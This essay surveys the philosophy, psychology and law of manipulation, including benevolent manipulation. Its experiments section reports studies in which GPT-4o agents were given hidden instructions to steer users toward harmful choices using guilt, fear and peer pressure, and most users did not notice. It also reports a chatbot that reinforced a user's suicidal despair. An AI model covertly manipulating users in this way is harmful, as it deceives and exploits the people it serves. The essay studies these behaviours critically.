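Allen Wood rejects definitions of manipulation that make wrongness part of its meaning, because he wants the word to pick out facts that can serve as reasons for condemning or approving of an influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example of such a definition is murder defined as wrongful homicide.

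If "manipulation" worked like "murder", we would need a counterpart to "killing" to describe what the father did to his children. When a court decides that a woman who killed in self-defence isn't a murderer, we can still say that she killed someone, and we still want to know whether she could have run away. Without a similar word for what the father did, saying that he didn't manipulate his children could easily suggest that he did nothing that needed a justification.

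The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism similarly recommends trying to define a concept without moral terms first, and accepting a moral definition only if that attempt fails to capture what we are talking about.

But a neutral definition leaves out the criticism in the word's everyday use. When a woman tells her husband to stop manipulating her, she is complaining. If the word were as neutral as "influencing", he could sensibly answer, "Yes, I am. What of it?" Some scientists do use it in nearly that way. The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues, for example, have written about how people manipulate one another, meaning little more than influence. That may suit a study of human behaviour, but someone who tells a friend that an app is manipulative means it as a warning.

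A definition can keep some of this critical force without making every instance of manipulation wrong. It can tie manipulation to something we already have reason to dislike, such as deception, while leaving open whether a particular deception was justified. Most of the accounts in the earlier sections do this. They explain why "manipulative" is usually a criticism, but still allow that the father manipulated his children and was right to do so.

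### Outweighed or defeated

If manipulation isn't wrong by definition, it could still always be wrong in fact, though hardly any philosophers think it is. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator who can get her to reveal its location only by manipulating her. The claim that Irving must not manipulate her, however many people die, is as hard to accept as Kant's view that lying is always wrong.

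A milder view is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh that one. Irving may manipulate the terrorist because the lives at stake matter more, but the manipulation still counts against what he does. So if he could find the bomb just as quickly by asking her a straightforward question, he should do that instead.

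One could also hold that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but special circumstances can defeat the presumption. When the presumption is defeated, there is no wrong left to outweigh, so Irving has no moral reason to prefer the straightforward question, even if it would work equally well.

These views can agree about what the guide may do on a given night but disagree about what its company should do next. Suppose a plain reminder gets 600 of every 1,000 users to put their phones away, and the message about letting their friends down gets 630. If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, the company has to justify putting undeserved guilt on all 1,000 users by the benefit of 30 more good nights, since the plain reminder would have secured the other 600. If the guide's kind aim defeats the presumption that manipulation is wrong, there is no wrong to justify,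 and the company can send whichever message works better.

By this measure, the father in the burning house is in a much stronger position than the company. His shouting had got nobody out, so he can count every child's life as a benefit of the trick.

Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. She holds that manipulation is presumed wrong, that this presumption is sometimes defeated, and that where it isn't, the wrong is still only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. The encyclopedia's examples of a defeated presumption are plays that work on the audience's emotions and misdirection in sport. A footballer who pretends to go left and then goes right has tricked the defender, but we don't think he should have looked for a more honest way to get past.

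This example doesn't support the view that kindness can defeat the presumption, because the footballer isn't being kind to the defender. He is allowed to trick the defender because both are playing a game that permits such tricks. If he sent the defender a false message saying that the defender's mother was ill, the game wouldn't excuse it, and neither would a sincere belief that the defender needed a rest.

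Other examples support the kind person better. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, and he counts it as manipulation to use non-rational influences to calm someone's insecurities so that people can get along. Suppose a guest is too nervous to talk to anyone, and the host asks about the guest's dog because she knows this will relax her. If this is manipulation, it is hard to find even a small reason against it. Anyone who thinks that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong must say either that the host did a tiny wrong or that she didn't manipulate her guest. Baron can say that the presumption is defeated. But the host's kindness may not be the only reason her question seems unobjectionable, since guests also expect such questions and can easily turn them aside.

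### The woman who is tempted to go back

The other story about Tonya, in which Irving manipulates her to stop her from returning to an abusive partner, is a harder test because the kindness is serious and the stakes are high. Suppose she is packing her bag when Irving falsely tells her that her partner has already moved another woman in, and so she unpacks.

Irving doesn't seem to have acted wrongly on balance. But suppose that Tonya had written herself a letter in the week she left, explaining why she must never go back, and that Irving could have read it to her with the same effect. Then he should have read it to her instead. The encyclopedia similarly concludes that the manipulation was plausibly still pro tanto wrong, because a non-manipulative way of helping would have been morally better. If so, Irving's kind aim helps outweigh the wrong but doesn't remove it.

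Someone could reply that we prefer the letter only because the lie is risky. Tonya may find out and then trust one of her few friends less. We can test this by supposing that her partner moves abroad the next day and she never learns the truth. Many people would still think the letter was better, though perhaps less confidently.

What is wrong with the lie in that case is surprisingly hard to explain. The lie protected Tonya, so it can't be wrong because it harmed her. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms people. If that were true, successfully manipulating someone for their own good would never be even slightly wrong, and defenders of nudges could end the debate by showing that nudges help.

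A more common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. But leaving was Tonya's own decision, and Irving helped her keep to it. A defender of this explanation could accept that his manipulation wasn't wrong at all, but would then have to explain away the preference for the letter. Or the defender could say that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy that evening while protecting it in the long run. This explains why the lie was justified even though the letter would have been better. It won't satisfy people who think we may not override someone's judgement now even to give her more freedom later. Renzo, who holds that even a benevolent manipulator imposes an end on the other person, doesn't need to show that Tonya's autonomy suffered overall.

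### Whether autonomy is the problem

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with it. In a 2005 paper, she points out that a manipulator doesn't take away someone's choice and normally relies on that person making one. Tonya decides for herself to unpack, and Irving's lie would have been useless if she couldn't make decisions.

Buss also denies that an autonomous person would want never to be manipulated. Manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life, she says, and are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is falling in love. A man who likes a woman may wait a day before answering her message, or arrange to be at a party where he will look his best. If he told her everything he was doing and why, there might be no romance, and she might regret that.

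A critic can answer that autonomy requires more than being able to choose. Tonya made her own choice, but she based it on false information about her own life. Someone who follows false directions to the station also chooses each turn, but she is less able to get there. This answer is limited when the manipulator is kind, because Irving's false information helped Tonya achieve exactly the goal she had chosen. The critic has to say that making decisions based on facts matters in itself, even when a mistake leads to the same result.

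The critic can also accept that Buss's examples are manipulation but deny that they are wrong. If the woman would welcome a little mystery, that may be why the man does nothing wrong. It doesn't follow that she would welcome his telling her that he has a fatal illness, even if he wanted only to make her happy. So Buss's argument counts against the claim that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, but it is compatible with a presumption against manipulation that depends on what people would accept.

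### Whether the wrong belongs to something else

In a 2023 paper, Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that being manipulative never makes an act wrong. On her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is because the manipulator infringes some other right, and the wrong is "nothing over and above" that infringement. She also thinks we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it.

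This explains several of the cases. Irving's lie to Tonya was plausibly wrong to some extent because it infringed her right that he not lie to her, whereas reading her the letter would have infringed no right. The host who asked about the dog infringed no right, so there is nothing to excuse. The company that used a false statistic to keep a user in its programme may have infringed her right to honest information about something she was paying for. A kind aim may help to justify infringing a right, but in each case it makes no moral difference whether the influence counts as manipulation.

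It is difficult to find an infringed right in every case where manipulation is clearly wrong. Suppose a man wants money from his sister. He tells no lies and makes no threats, but he spends an afternoon reminding her of every time she let the family down, until she feels so worthless that she pays him. He has surely wronged her, but it is hard to say which of her rights he infringed. If she had told him about some of these failures in confidence, he may have infringed a right that he not use her confidences against her, and we have reasons unrelated to manipulation to believe in such a right. If he knew about them only because he was there, Gibert's defender might propose a right not to be made to feel worthless for someone else's profit. But that looks rather like a right against manipulation under another name, and according to the encyclopedia, a right invented to fit the case would make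 Gibert's view ad hoc.

The case is harder still if the man does the same thing to get his sister to stop drinking. If he infringes a right, it is the same right as before, and his love for her might justify infringing it. If he infringes none, then on Gibert's view he has nothing to justify, even if she would have stopped after an ordinary conversation. People who find that hard to accept have a reason to think that the manipulation itself matters morally.

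### What asking beforehand could change

A person's agreement could matter a great deal on Gibert's view, because people can often waive their rights. It also matters if, as Patricia Greenspan suggests, manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, because the people in the relationship can sometimes set those terms in advance.

Consent also affects whether an influence is paternalistic. According to the encyclopedia's entry on paternalism, one person acts paternalistically towards another only if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent and does so only because he believes it will be good for her. So if Tonya had asked Irving to trick her, he wouldn't be acting paternalistically, but on Noggle's account he would still be manipulating her.

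A woman who is giving up smoking might say to her flatmate, "Hide my cigarettes, and if I ask, tell me you've thrown them away." That evening she asks, and the flatmate says they are in the bin. Her request could defeat the presumption that the manipulation is wrong, much as playing football defeats it for a feint. It is hard to see why the flatmate should have looked for a more honest method, since the woman chose this one.

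Cheung describes a smoker who often says she wants to quit but keeps putting it off. She is now attracted to someone you both know, and you consider hinting that he would never go out with a smoker, though you have no idea whether that is true. In another version, you know that he wouldn't mind. She has told you what she wants, but she hasn't agreed to let you mislead her about a man she likes. Cheung suggests asking whether she has invited your help, whether the deception is necessary, and how she would react if she found out, and concludes that the answer depends on your assessment of her. But you could also ask her beforehand whether she would want a friend to trick her into quitting. The question might put her on her guard for a week or two, but that would be better than having to guess.

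A person can ask for help without agreeing to the method. In a Buddhist story that Cheung retells, Kisā Gotamī carries her dead child and begs the Buddha for medicine. He tells her to bring him a mustard seed from a house where nobody has ever died. She goes from door to door, finds that every family has lost someone, and begins to accept her loss. Cheung thinks the deception might even deserve praise. But she asked for medicine for her child, so her request doesn't show that she agreed to a hopeless search. If the Buddha was right to send her, it was because of what he knew about her and what the search would do for her.

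She was grateful later and became a nun, but later gratitude is weaker evidence than earlier agreement because the influence may have produced it. The girl the preacher frightened into staying in his church might thank him when she is thirty. Earlier agreement avoids this problem unless someone manipulated her into giving it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, and the same would apply if a company used a misleading sign-up page to get users' permission to manipulate them.

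The guide could ask its user in the afternoon, when she is rested, which messages she is willing to get at 11:40 p.m. She might say that a little guilt about her friends works for her, even if they wouldn't really mind, and then the company has little to excuse when it sends the line about letting them down. But if she chooses a plain reminder and the guide sends that line anyway because it gets more people to bed, the company's kind purpose has to outweigh her refusal as well as the guilt.

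## What experiments show about kind and self-serving aims

The guide's user might be less bothered by a little guilt if she knew that the company wanted her to sleep, but she might still call the message manipulation. She may also have no way of finding out what the company wants. Some experiments test whether the aim or the result of an influence changes how people judge it, and others test whether people notice a hidden aim while talking to an AI system.

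### An app from a source people trust

Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, asked Americans to imagine an app that strongly influences what they eat. The analysis covers 428 people, each of whom read one of four versions. The app either sent text messages giving reasons to eat healthily or flashed subliminal images of healthy food without giving reasons. In every version, a local health centre had recommended the app. In two versions, readers imagined being a "health nut" who used the centre regularly and was confident that its mission matched their own interests. In the other two, they imagined that they had never used the centre and didn't know its mission. People then rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence would be, each on a scale from 1 to 100.

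Participants rated the app as less manipulative when it gave reasons, and also when it came from a trusted source. A regression estimating each factor's contribution gave weights of −11 for reasons and −8.9 for trust. But trust reduced manipulation ratings less when the app used subliminal images than when it gave reasons.

People rated subliminal images from a trusted centre as somewhat less objectionable, and more welcome, than reasons from a centre they didn't know, but not as less manipulative. We would expect this if trust does more to excuse a hidden influence than to stop it from being manipulation. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because Niker and colleagues designed the three rating questions to measure a single attitude, which they call "undueness", and not to separate judgments about whether an influence is manipulation from judgments about blame.

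The app also had the same aim in every version, to promote healthy eating. The versions differed in how much the reader knew about the centre and in what the reader wanted. A health nut already wants to eat well, which could make the influence seem less manipulative even if the centre cared only about its funding. The researchers call the trusted sources "preauthorized", but nobody in the story gives the centre permission to flash images at them.

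In a second story, someone persuades the reader not to vote for the mayor. People found this less manipulative when it came from a close friend who shared their worldview than when it came from an acquaintance whose views they didn't know. A follow-up with 382 people separated shared worldview from familiarity. Shared worldview had a weight of −6.3 on the ratings of manipulation, while familiarity had a weight of −2.7, which was borderline significant. A shared worldview isn't a benevolent aim either, since a friend who agrees with the reader about politics may still be trying to get a job at the town hall.

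### A goal people approve of

Other researchers have varied the purpose of an influence more directly. According to Harvard Kennedy School, they found that people judged government nudges more unethical, coercive and manipulative when the examples served policies they opposed, or when a politician they opposed had introduced them. Experienced policymakers showed the same bias. The bias disappeared when the researchers described the nudges without mentioning a specific use or sponsor, according to an article of theirs that The Living Library reposted.

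People's opinion of a goal can affect whether they call the method manipulative. In these experiments it also affected whether they called the method coercive, even though a nudge doesn't become harder to refuse because it serves an opposing political party's policy. Perhaps people who dislike a policy will agree with almost any criticism of how a government promotes it. If so, the ratings are better evidence of what people approve of than of which influences they would count as manipulation on reflection. The experiments also don't compare kind aims with selfish ones, since someone can oppose a policy while accepting that the politician behind it means well.

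A marketing study looked at how the results of advertising, rather than its aims, affect moral judgments. In *Depends on the Consequences*, Johnson, Barlow and Ghuman (2020) asked 50 people how morally wrong it would be to run various advertising campaigns, such as one that persuades 10% of its audience to buy a healthy snack. They conclude that people object to a highly persuasive campaign only when its consequences are bad. However, they write at one point in their results that disapproval rose as the consequences got better, which contradicts their chart, and they report a p-value of 1.8, when the maximum possible is 1. Even if their conclusion is right, it concerns wrongness, and a person can think a campaign harmless and still call it manipulative.

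### Noticing what an agent is after

The guide's user can judge the company's aim only if she has some idea what it is, and people may be less suspicious of software than of one another. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people attributed more ulterior motives to humans than to AI systems, even when the researchers had tried to make both seem equally likely to have such motives.

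Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an AI system has an ulterior motive. Their 233 participants each talked to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. Some participants made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the rest made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each hypothetical scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful tracker was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten turns.

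The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help for the user's benefit. A second agent was to secretly promote one of the harmful options. It would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, including charm and guilt trips.

The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the good one, and how many mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their feedback.

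| Choice and agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the good option | Mentioned an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

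The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for switches to a harmful financial option (35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the second agent), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

Most people who talked to an agent with a hidden aim didn't mention a hidden aim, and most described the agent as helpful. In the financial tasks, 86.8% described the second agent as helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. The list of tactics didn't lead to more harmful choices, but more people became suspicious of the agent that had it, at least in the financial tasks.

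These figures may understate how many people noticed, because Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the agent had ulterior motives, and some could have been suspicious without mentioning it. The groups were also small, averaging about 39 people (233 divided among six groups), so 28.9% is roughly eleven people.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a bad aim from the effect of hiding it, because the second and third agents both had a bad aim and hid it, and no agent secretly steered people towards the good option. People who talked to the neutral agent about money still switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of cases, so good instructions weren't enough to protect them.

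### The same hidden method with a kind aim

In a larger experiment, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Four of the six groups talked to an agent with a secret aim. For two of these groups the aim was harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent on the AI system. For the other two it was what the researchers call prosocial, such as encouraging the user to find support from other people.

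The researchers gave the harmful and prosocial agents identical instructions except for the aim. Both had to hide their aim, steer the conversation towards it and make it seem like the best choice. At each turn, both could use one of three tactics, drawn from a list that included guilt, fear and peer pressure, or use none. This is close to the comparison between the feed and the guide, but if the prosocial agents chose to use no tactic more often, the two kinds of agent differed in method as well as in aim.

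Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a relevant statement from 0 to 100. A positive shift means their ratings moved toward the agent's aim.

| Agent | Average shift, generic advice | Average shift, personalised advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial hidden aim | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| No hidden aim | +3.45 | −0.50 |

The harmful agents clearly changed people's beliefs, while the average shifts for the prosocial agents were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Personalising the advice using a questionnaire about the participant's background and values made no significant difference.

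Hidden influence with a kind aim may work better than the near-zero average shift in the prosocial groups suggests. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prosocial agents were often arguing for things people already believed. Someone who starts at 90 on a statement about the importance of rest can move up by only 10 points. The researchers also wrote the statements to fit each hidden aim, so the harmful and prosocial agents weren't trying to change the same belief from the same starting point. Individual shifts in the prosocial groups had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, so many people moved a good deal in one direction or the other despite the small average.

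The result shows that a harmful aim can change an influence's effects even when the instructions about method are the same, which matters on an effect-based account. It doesn't show that the prosocial agents weren't manipulating anyone, and the researchers count all four agents with hidden aims as manipulative. They first identify manipulation by features such as hiddenness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and only then use the agent's aim to ask whether the manipulation is wrong.

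People may be much better at resisting a hidden aim when someone points out the tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an agent that was trying to move them towards a negative belief. Some saw notices during the conversation that identified the agent's manipulative tactics. Their beliefs moved 3.30 points towards the agent's goal on average, compared with 15.30 points for people who saw no notices.

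This agent was highly manipulative by Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test, which is whether an influence would still work if the influencer revealed it. But we don't know whether the notices would reduce the influence of an agent with a kind aim as much. If they did, people might also become less willing to accept good advice.

### Changing only the aim

No published experiment seems to have asked people directly whether an influence is manipulation while changing nothing but the influencer's aim. Several come close.

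Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in Britain to place 40 techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. Giving logical reasons averaged 1.92, making someone feel guilty 4.49 and applying peer pressure 4.87. The message about letting one's friends down combines guilt and peer pressure. But the instructions always described an action that would benefit the persuader, so the study can't show whether guilt seems less manipulative when it comes from someone kind. Repeating the study with an action that would benefit the other person would help answer that.

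The same ratings don't fit well with the view that manipulation has to be hidden. On another seven-point scale, higher scores meant that the speaker's intentions were harder to detect. Being friendly and helpful scored 5.06, and making someone feel guilty scored 3.13. Yet on the first scale, people placed friendliness, at 2.96, nearer the persuasion end than they placed guilt.

Wróbel, Zickfeld and Ciesielski (2025), in *The honesty behind tears*, varied whether a person was trying to influence anyone. Their 1,893 participants, from four countries, saw photographs of people with short descriptions. In one description, the person was trying to get a medical receptionist to let them jump the waiting list. In the version used for comparison, the person was just talking to the receptionist before seeing a doctor. Participants rated people who were trying to influence someone as more manipulative,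 by a moderate 0.42 standard deviations. Since jumping a queue is also selfish, the ratings don't show how participants would have judged someone who wanted to get a sick stranger seen sooner.

Shen and colleagues varied the agent's aim and asked participants how manipulative the agent had been. But the question explained "manipulative" as having a hidden incentive that the agent was trying to push the user towards, so anyone who accepted that explanation would have to call a kind agent manipulative if its aim was hidden. Trained annotators also rated a small sample of conversations, and their manipulation ratings almost perfectly separated all four groups with hidden aims, including the prosocial ones, from the groups without. This suggests that a kind aim didn't make the agents' behaviour seem less like manipulation. But the annotators were following the researchers' instructions, and in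 a check on 17 conversations, two of them gave the same manipulation rating only 35.3% of the time.

A better experiment would keep both the method and the result the same. Suppose two companies send a user the message about her streak, and in both cases she stops watching and goes to sleep. One company wants her to sleep, while the other wants to save money on its servers at night. The researchers would also have to tell participants that both companies know her friends don't care. Otherwise, participants might assume that the kind company sincerely thought her guilt was deserved, and the two messages would then differ under Noggle's 1996 account for a reason other than kindness. Finally, the researchers would need to ask separately whether each message was manipulation and whether it was wrong.

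If people called both messages manipulation but judged the kind company's message less wrong, they would be treating kindness as an excuse. If they called only the other company's message manipulation, the result would be harder to interpret. Kindness might affect what they mean by the word, or they might be reluctant to criticise a company they approve of, as with the nudges. Klenk thinks there are strong reasons to doubt that people's opinions entirely determine what counts as manipulation, and he asks which personal and situational factors make their judgements reliable. A philosopher could therefore reject the majority's answer, but would have to explain why so many people had misapplied an everyday word.

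## What laws and AI developers' rules ask about aims

A regulator deciding whether the guide may send its message starts from the wording of a rule, regardless of what most people would call the message. In the European Union, that rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks the rule can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

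The ban covers anyone who markets, supplies or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, "purposefully manipulative" techniques or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
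3. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

None of these conditions makes an exception for people who mean well. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

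### The technique

The first condition is close to a process-based account. The European Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. A message that software times for when a user is tired could fit this description, whether it comes from the feed or the guide.

The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist", according to recital 29 of the Act (an introductory paragraph that explains the ban) in the text published by the Council of the EU. So the message isn't outside the ban just because the woman knows her streak is making her feel guilty.

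The Commission describes a deceptive technique as one that presents false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. So the guide's line "People who stop now usually regret it" could count as deceptive if it is false, even if the company believed it because of a bad survey. A true statement could also count, since the Commission suggests drawing on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead people because of how a seller presents it.

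### "Purposefully" manipulative, but only in effect

The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but "or the effect" seems not to, so it is unclear how someone could manipulate purposefully if the distortion was only an effect.

One answer is that the two phrases apply to different things, the technique and the distortion of judgement. A designer can choose a guilt-inducing line on purpose, to get people to go to bed, without wanting to impair anyone's judgement. If the line does impair their judgement, the technique was purposeful and the distortion was an effect. On this reading, the designer's kind purpose is no defence, but the rule covers her only if she chose the technique on purpose.

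The European Commission says that a technique can be purposefully manipulative if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. It also says that the EU AI Act's ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, such as a model that has learned to manipulate from its training data or from people's ratings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even where nobody intends to manipulate.

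But the Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The word "purposefully" therefore still has some effect. The label "Give up on my sleep" on the guide's cancellation page might be incidental when the software first tests it, but hardly once the software has kept it because of its results.

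While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) suggested a way to draw this line in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They combined Carroll and colleagues' behavioural notion of intent with a test from the legal scholar Hal Ashton. Under this test, a system aims at an outcome through an action if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that the action will lead to it, and gains from it. The feed passes because it could have sent no message, it counts the minutes a user watches, it has learned which lines add minutes, and it gets more reward for more minutes. The guide passes for the same reasons, except that it counts the nights on which the user puts her phone away. A system can therefore meet the test whether its reward is benevolent or selfish.

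Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks the word "purposefully" sets an exceptionally high bar. Krook discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had reinforced his despair about the climate. The company directly intended to give users a friendly, engaging experience, and his death did not serve its indirect aim of holding their attention. The company could easily defend itself if the law required intent to cause such an outcome.

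Yet Krook also argues that intention in the Act means reasonable foreseeability, so that a company can be taken to intend any harm it could have foreseen. This argument relies on a recital in the European Parliament's 2023 draft. The adopted recital 29 is weaker. It may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour, under that recital, when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. This doesn't imply that a company intends everything it could have foreseen. But the question matters less because the recital's next sentence makes clear that the ban doesn't require an intention to cause significant harm. Krook's own summary of the ban mentions only techniques with the "objective" of distorting behaviour and omits the words "or the effect", which seem to lower the bar.

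Another ban in the same article has a stricter purpose requirement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban, which covers AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to its recitals, someone who uses such a system breaks the ban only if they use it for that purpose, not if they generate an image accidentally. The manipulation ban has no similar protection for users of AI systems.

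### How much distortion, and how much harm

Many everyday messages will fall outside the ban because they don't affect people enough. The European Commission says a technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision. Authorities should usually consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets, but they can look at particular individuals if the system tailors its influence to each person.

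The Commission points out that the average-consumer test in consumer law isn't statistical, so a regulator wouldn't need to show that a particular percentage of people had changed their minds. She could ask how the line about users letting their friends down affects a reasonably observant person who is tired and worried about her friends. She could therefore find that the line affects the average user even if it gets only 30 more of every 1,000 users to put their phones away than a plain reminder does.

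Significant harm is the condition that separates the feed from the guide. The Commission's factors for judging it include how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. One late night is unlikely to count, but recital 29 includes harms that build up over time. The Commission gives the example of addictive design that causes anxiety and depression, which then lead to insomnia. A feed that deprives someone of an hour's sleep every night for two years is much closer to being banned than a guide that makes her feel guilty for a minute and gets her to bed.

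This test depends on how much harm the influence does, not on whether it creates a false belief. If the guide gives her a false belief that does her no serious harm, the ban doesn't apply, even if the company knew the belief was false. The ban also wouldn't apply to a feed whose false claims led to nothing worse than a few dull evenings for its users.

### Where well-meant systems fall

Several of the European Commission's examples involve systems with a good purpose.

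| System | Does the ban apply? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A well-being chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise dangerously | Yes | Serious injury is foreseeable and the company hasn't taken proper precautions |
| A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | No | The discomfort is temporary, and the health benefits outweigh it |
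| A language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly | No | Users know about the techniques and freely agree to them |
| Security training that tricks people with imitation phishing messages | No | The deception is temporary, teaches them something and does no significant harm |

The company behind the well-being chatbot wanted its users to be healthy, but the Commission says the ban applies even if the company intended neither the behaviour nor the harm. The ban could also apply to the guide. Some insomnia treatments restrict the hours a person spends in bed, and lack of sleep can trigger seizures in people with epilepsy. If the guide used guilt to get every user to stay up until 2 a.m., and its company never asked whether any of them had epilepsy, the company's wish to help them sleep would not protect it from the ban.

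The smoking chatbot falls outside the ban because of its effect on people, and its benevolent aim matters mainly because it makes a good result more likely. If a company that sells nicotine gum built an identical chatbot to make money, and it helped smokers just as much, the harm condition would apply in the same way. The Commission also says that the smoking chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits. A chatbot that also steered smokers towards one brand of gum wouldn't fit that description, although the ban would still require significant harm.

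The Commission lists the smoking chatbot under manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, so the law allows the chatbot but still counts it as manipulative. However, the Commission says that the language-learning system "is not manipulative" if it is transparent and users are free to refuse. Consent therefore determines whether that system counts as manipulative. This is surprising for subliminal techniques, because a learner who has agreed to them still can't notice each one as it works on her.

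According to the guidelines, manipulation "often aims at benefitting the manipulator" at the other person's expense, whereas lawful persuasion aligns the interests of both. The word "often" makes selfishness a typical feature of manipulation rather than a requirement.

### The room left for medical treatment

While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament proposed an explicit exception for subliminal techniques in AI systems "intended to be used for approved therapeutical purposes", if people gave specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues agreed that persuasion or even manipulation can be crucial to some psychiatric treatment. But they warned that a company might claim the exception by writing a therapeutic purpose into its terms of service, and they wanted a licensing system for AI therapies.

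The adopted ban contains no such exception. Recital 29 instead says the ban should not affect medical treatment, including psychological therapy and physical rehabilitation, as long as the treatment follows the relevant law and medical standards, such as explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. A therapeutic purpose alone is therefore not enough to exempt an app from the ban, and a sentence in its terms of service does not make it medical treatment.

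A clinic that used the guide to treat a patient's insomnia, with her explicit consent, might be able to rely on this recital. The company that sells the guide to anyone with a phone probably couldn't, even if its messages were identical and it meant well, because the recital protects a regulated relationship in which someone has professional duties to the patient.

A message that falls outside the ban can still be unlawful. The European Commission notes that EU consumer law also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, whether or not they cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that mislead or pressure people into doing what they may not want. The guide's cancellation page could be unlawful under consumer law even though nobody who stayed in the programme came to serious harm.

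### Sunstein's proposal for a right

Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. It roughly defines manipulation as a form of trickery that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This is narrower than his 2015 definition, under which an influence was manipulative if it didn't sufficiently engage that capacity. An openly sulking husband isn't obviously tricking anyone, so the new definition may not cover him. It still covers the friend who invents a figure about cancer, because it includes trickery meant for someone's own good.

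Sunstein recognises that a general right not to be manipulated would be vague and might forbid too much, so he would begin by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real agreement. He compares the worst manipulation to theft. On that comparison, a company that tricks a subscriber into another month of the guide has taken her money, and its belief that the programme is good for her doesn't change that. The message that sends her to bed is a less natural target for prohibition, because it takes nothing from her that she wanted to keep.

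### What developers tell their own models

AI companies also write rules for their models, and these rules can apply to a single sentence in a conversation that no regulator would examine.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, focuses on the means of influence. Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The last requirement resembles Noggle's ideals. If the guide ran on Claude, it could remind the user that she was exhausted after last week's late nights, because her worry about another late night would fit the facts. It couldn't tell her she was letting her friends down if they would hardly notice.

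Anthropic makes no general exception for manipulation that benefits the user, and its honesty standard for Claude rules out even white lies. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out. Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test is similar, but it depends on whether the influence would survive disclosure rather than on the influencer's willingness to disclose it.

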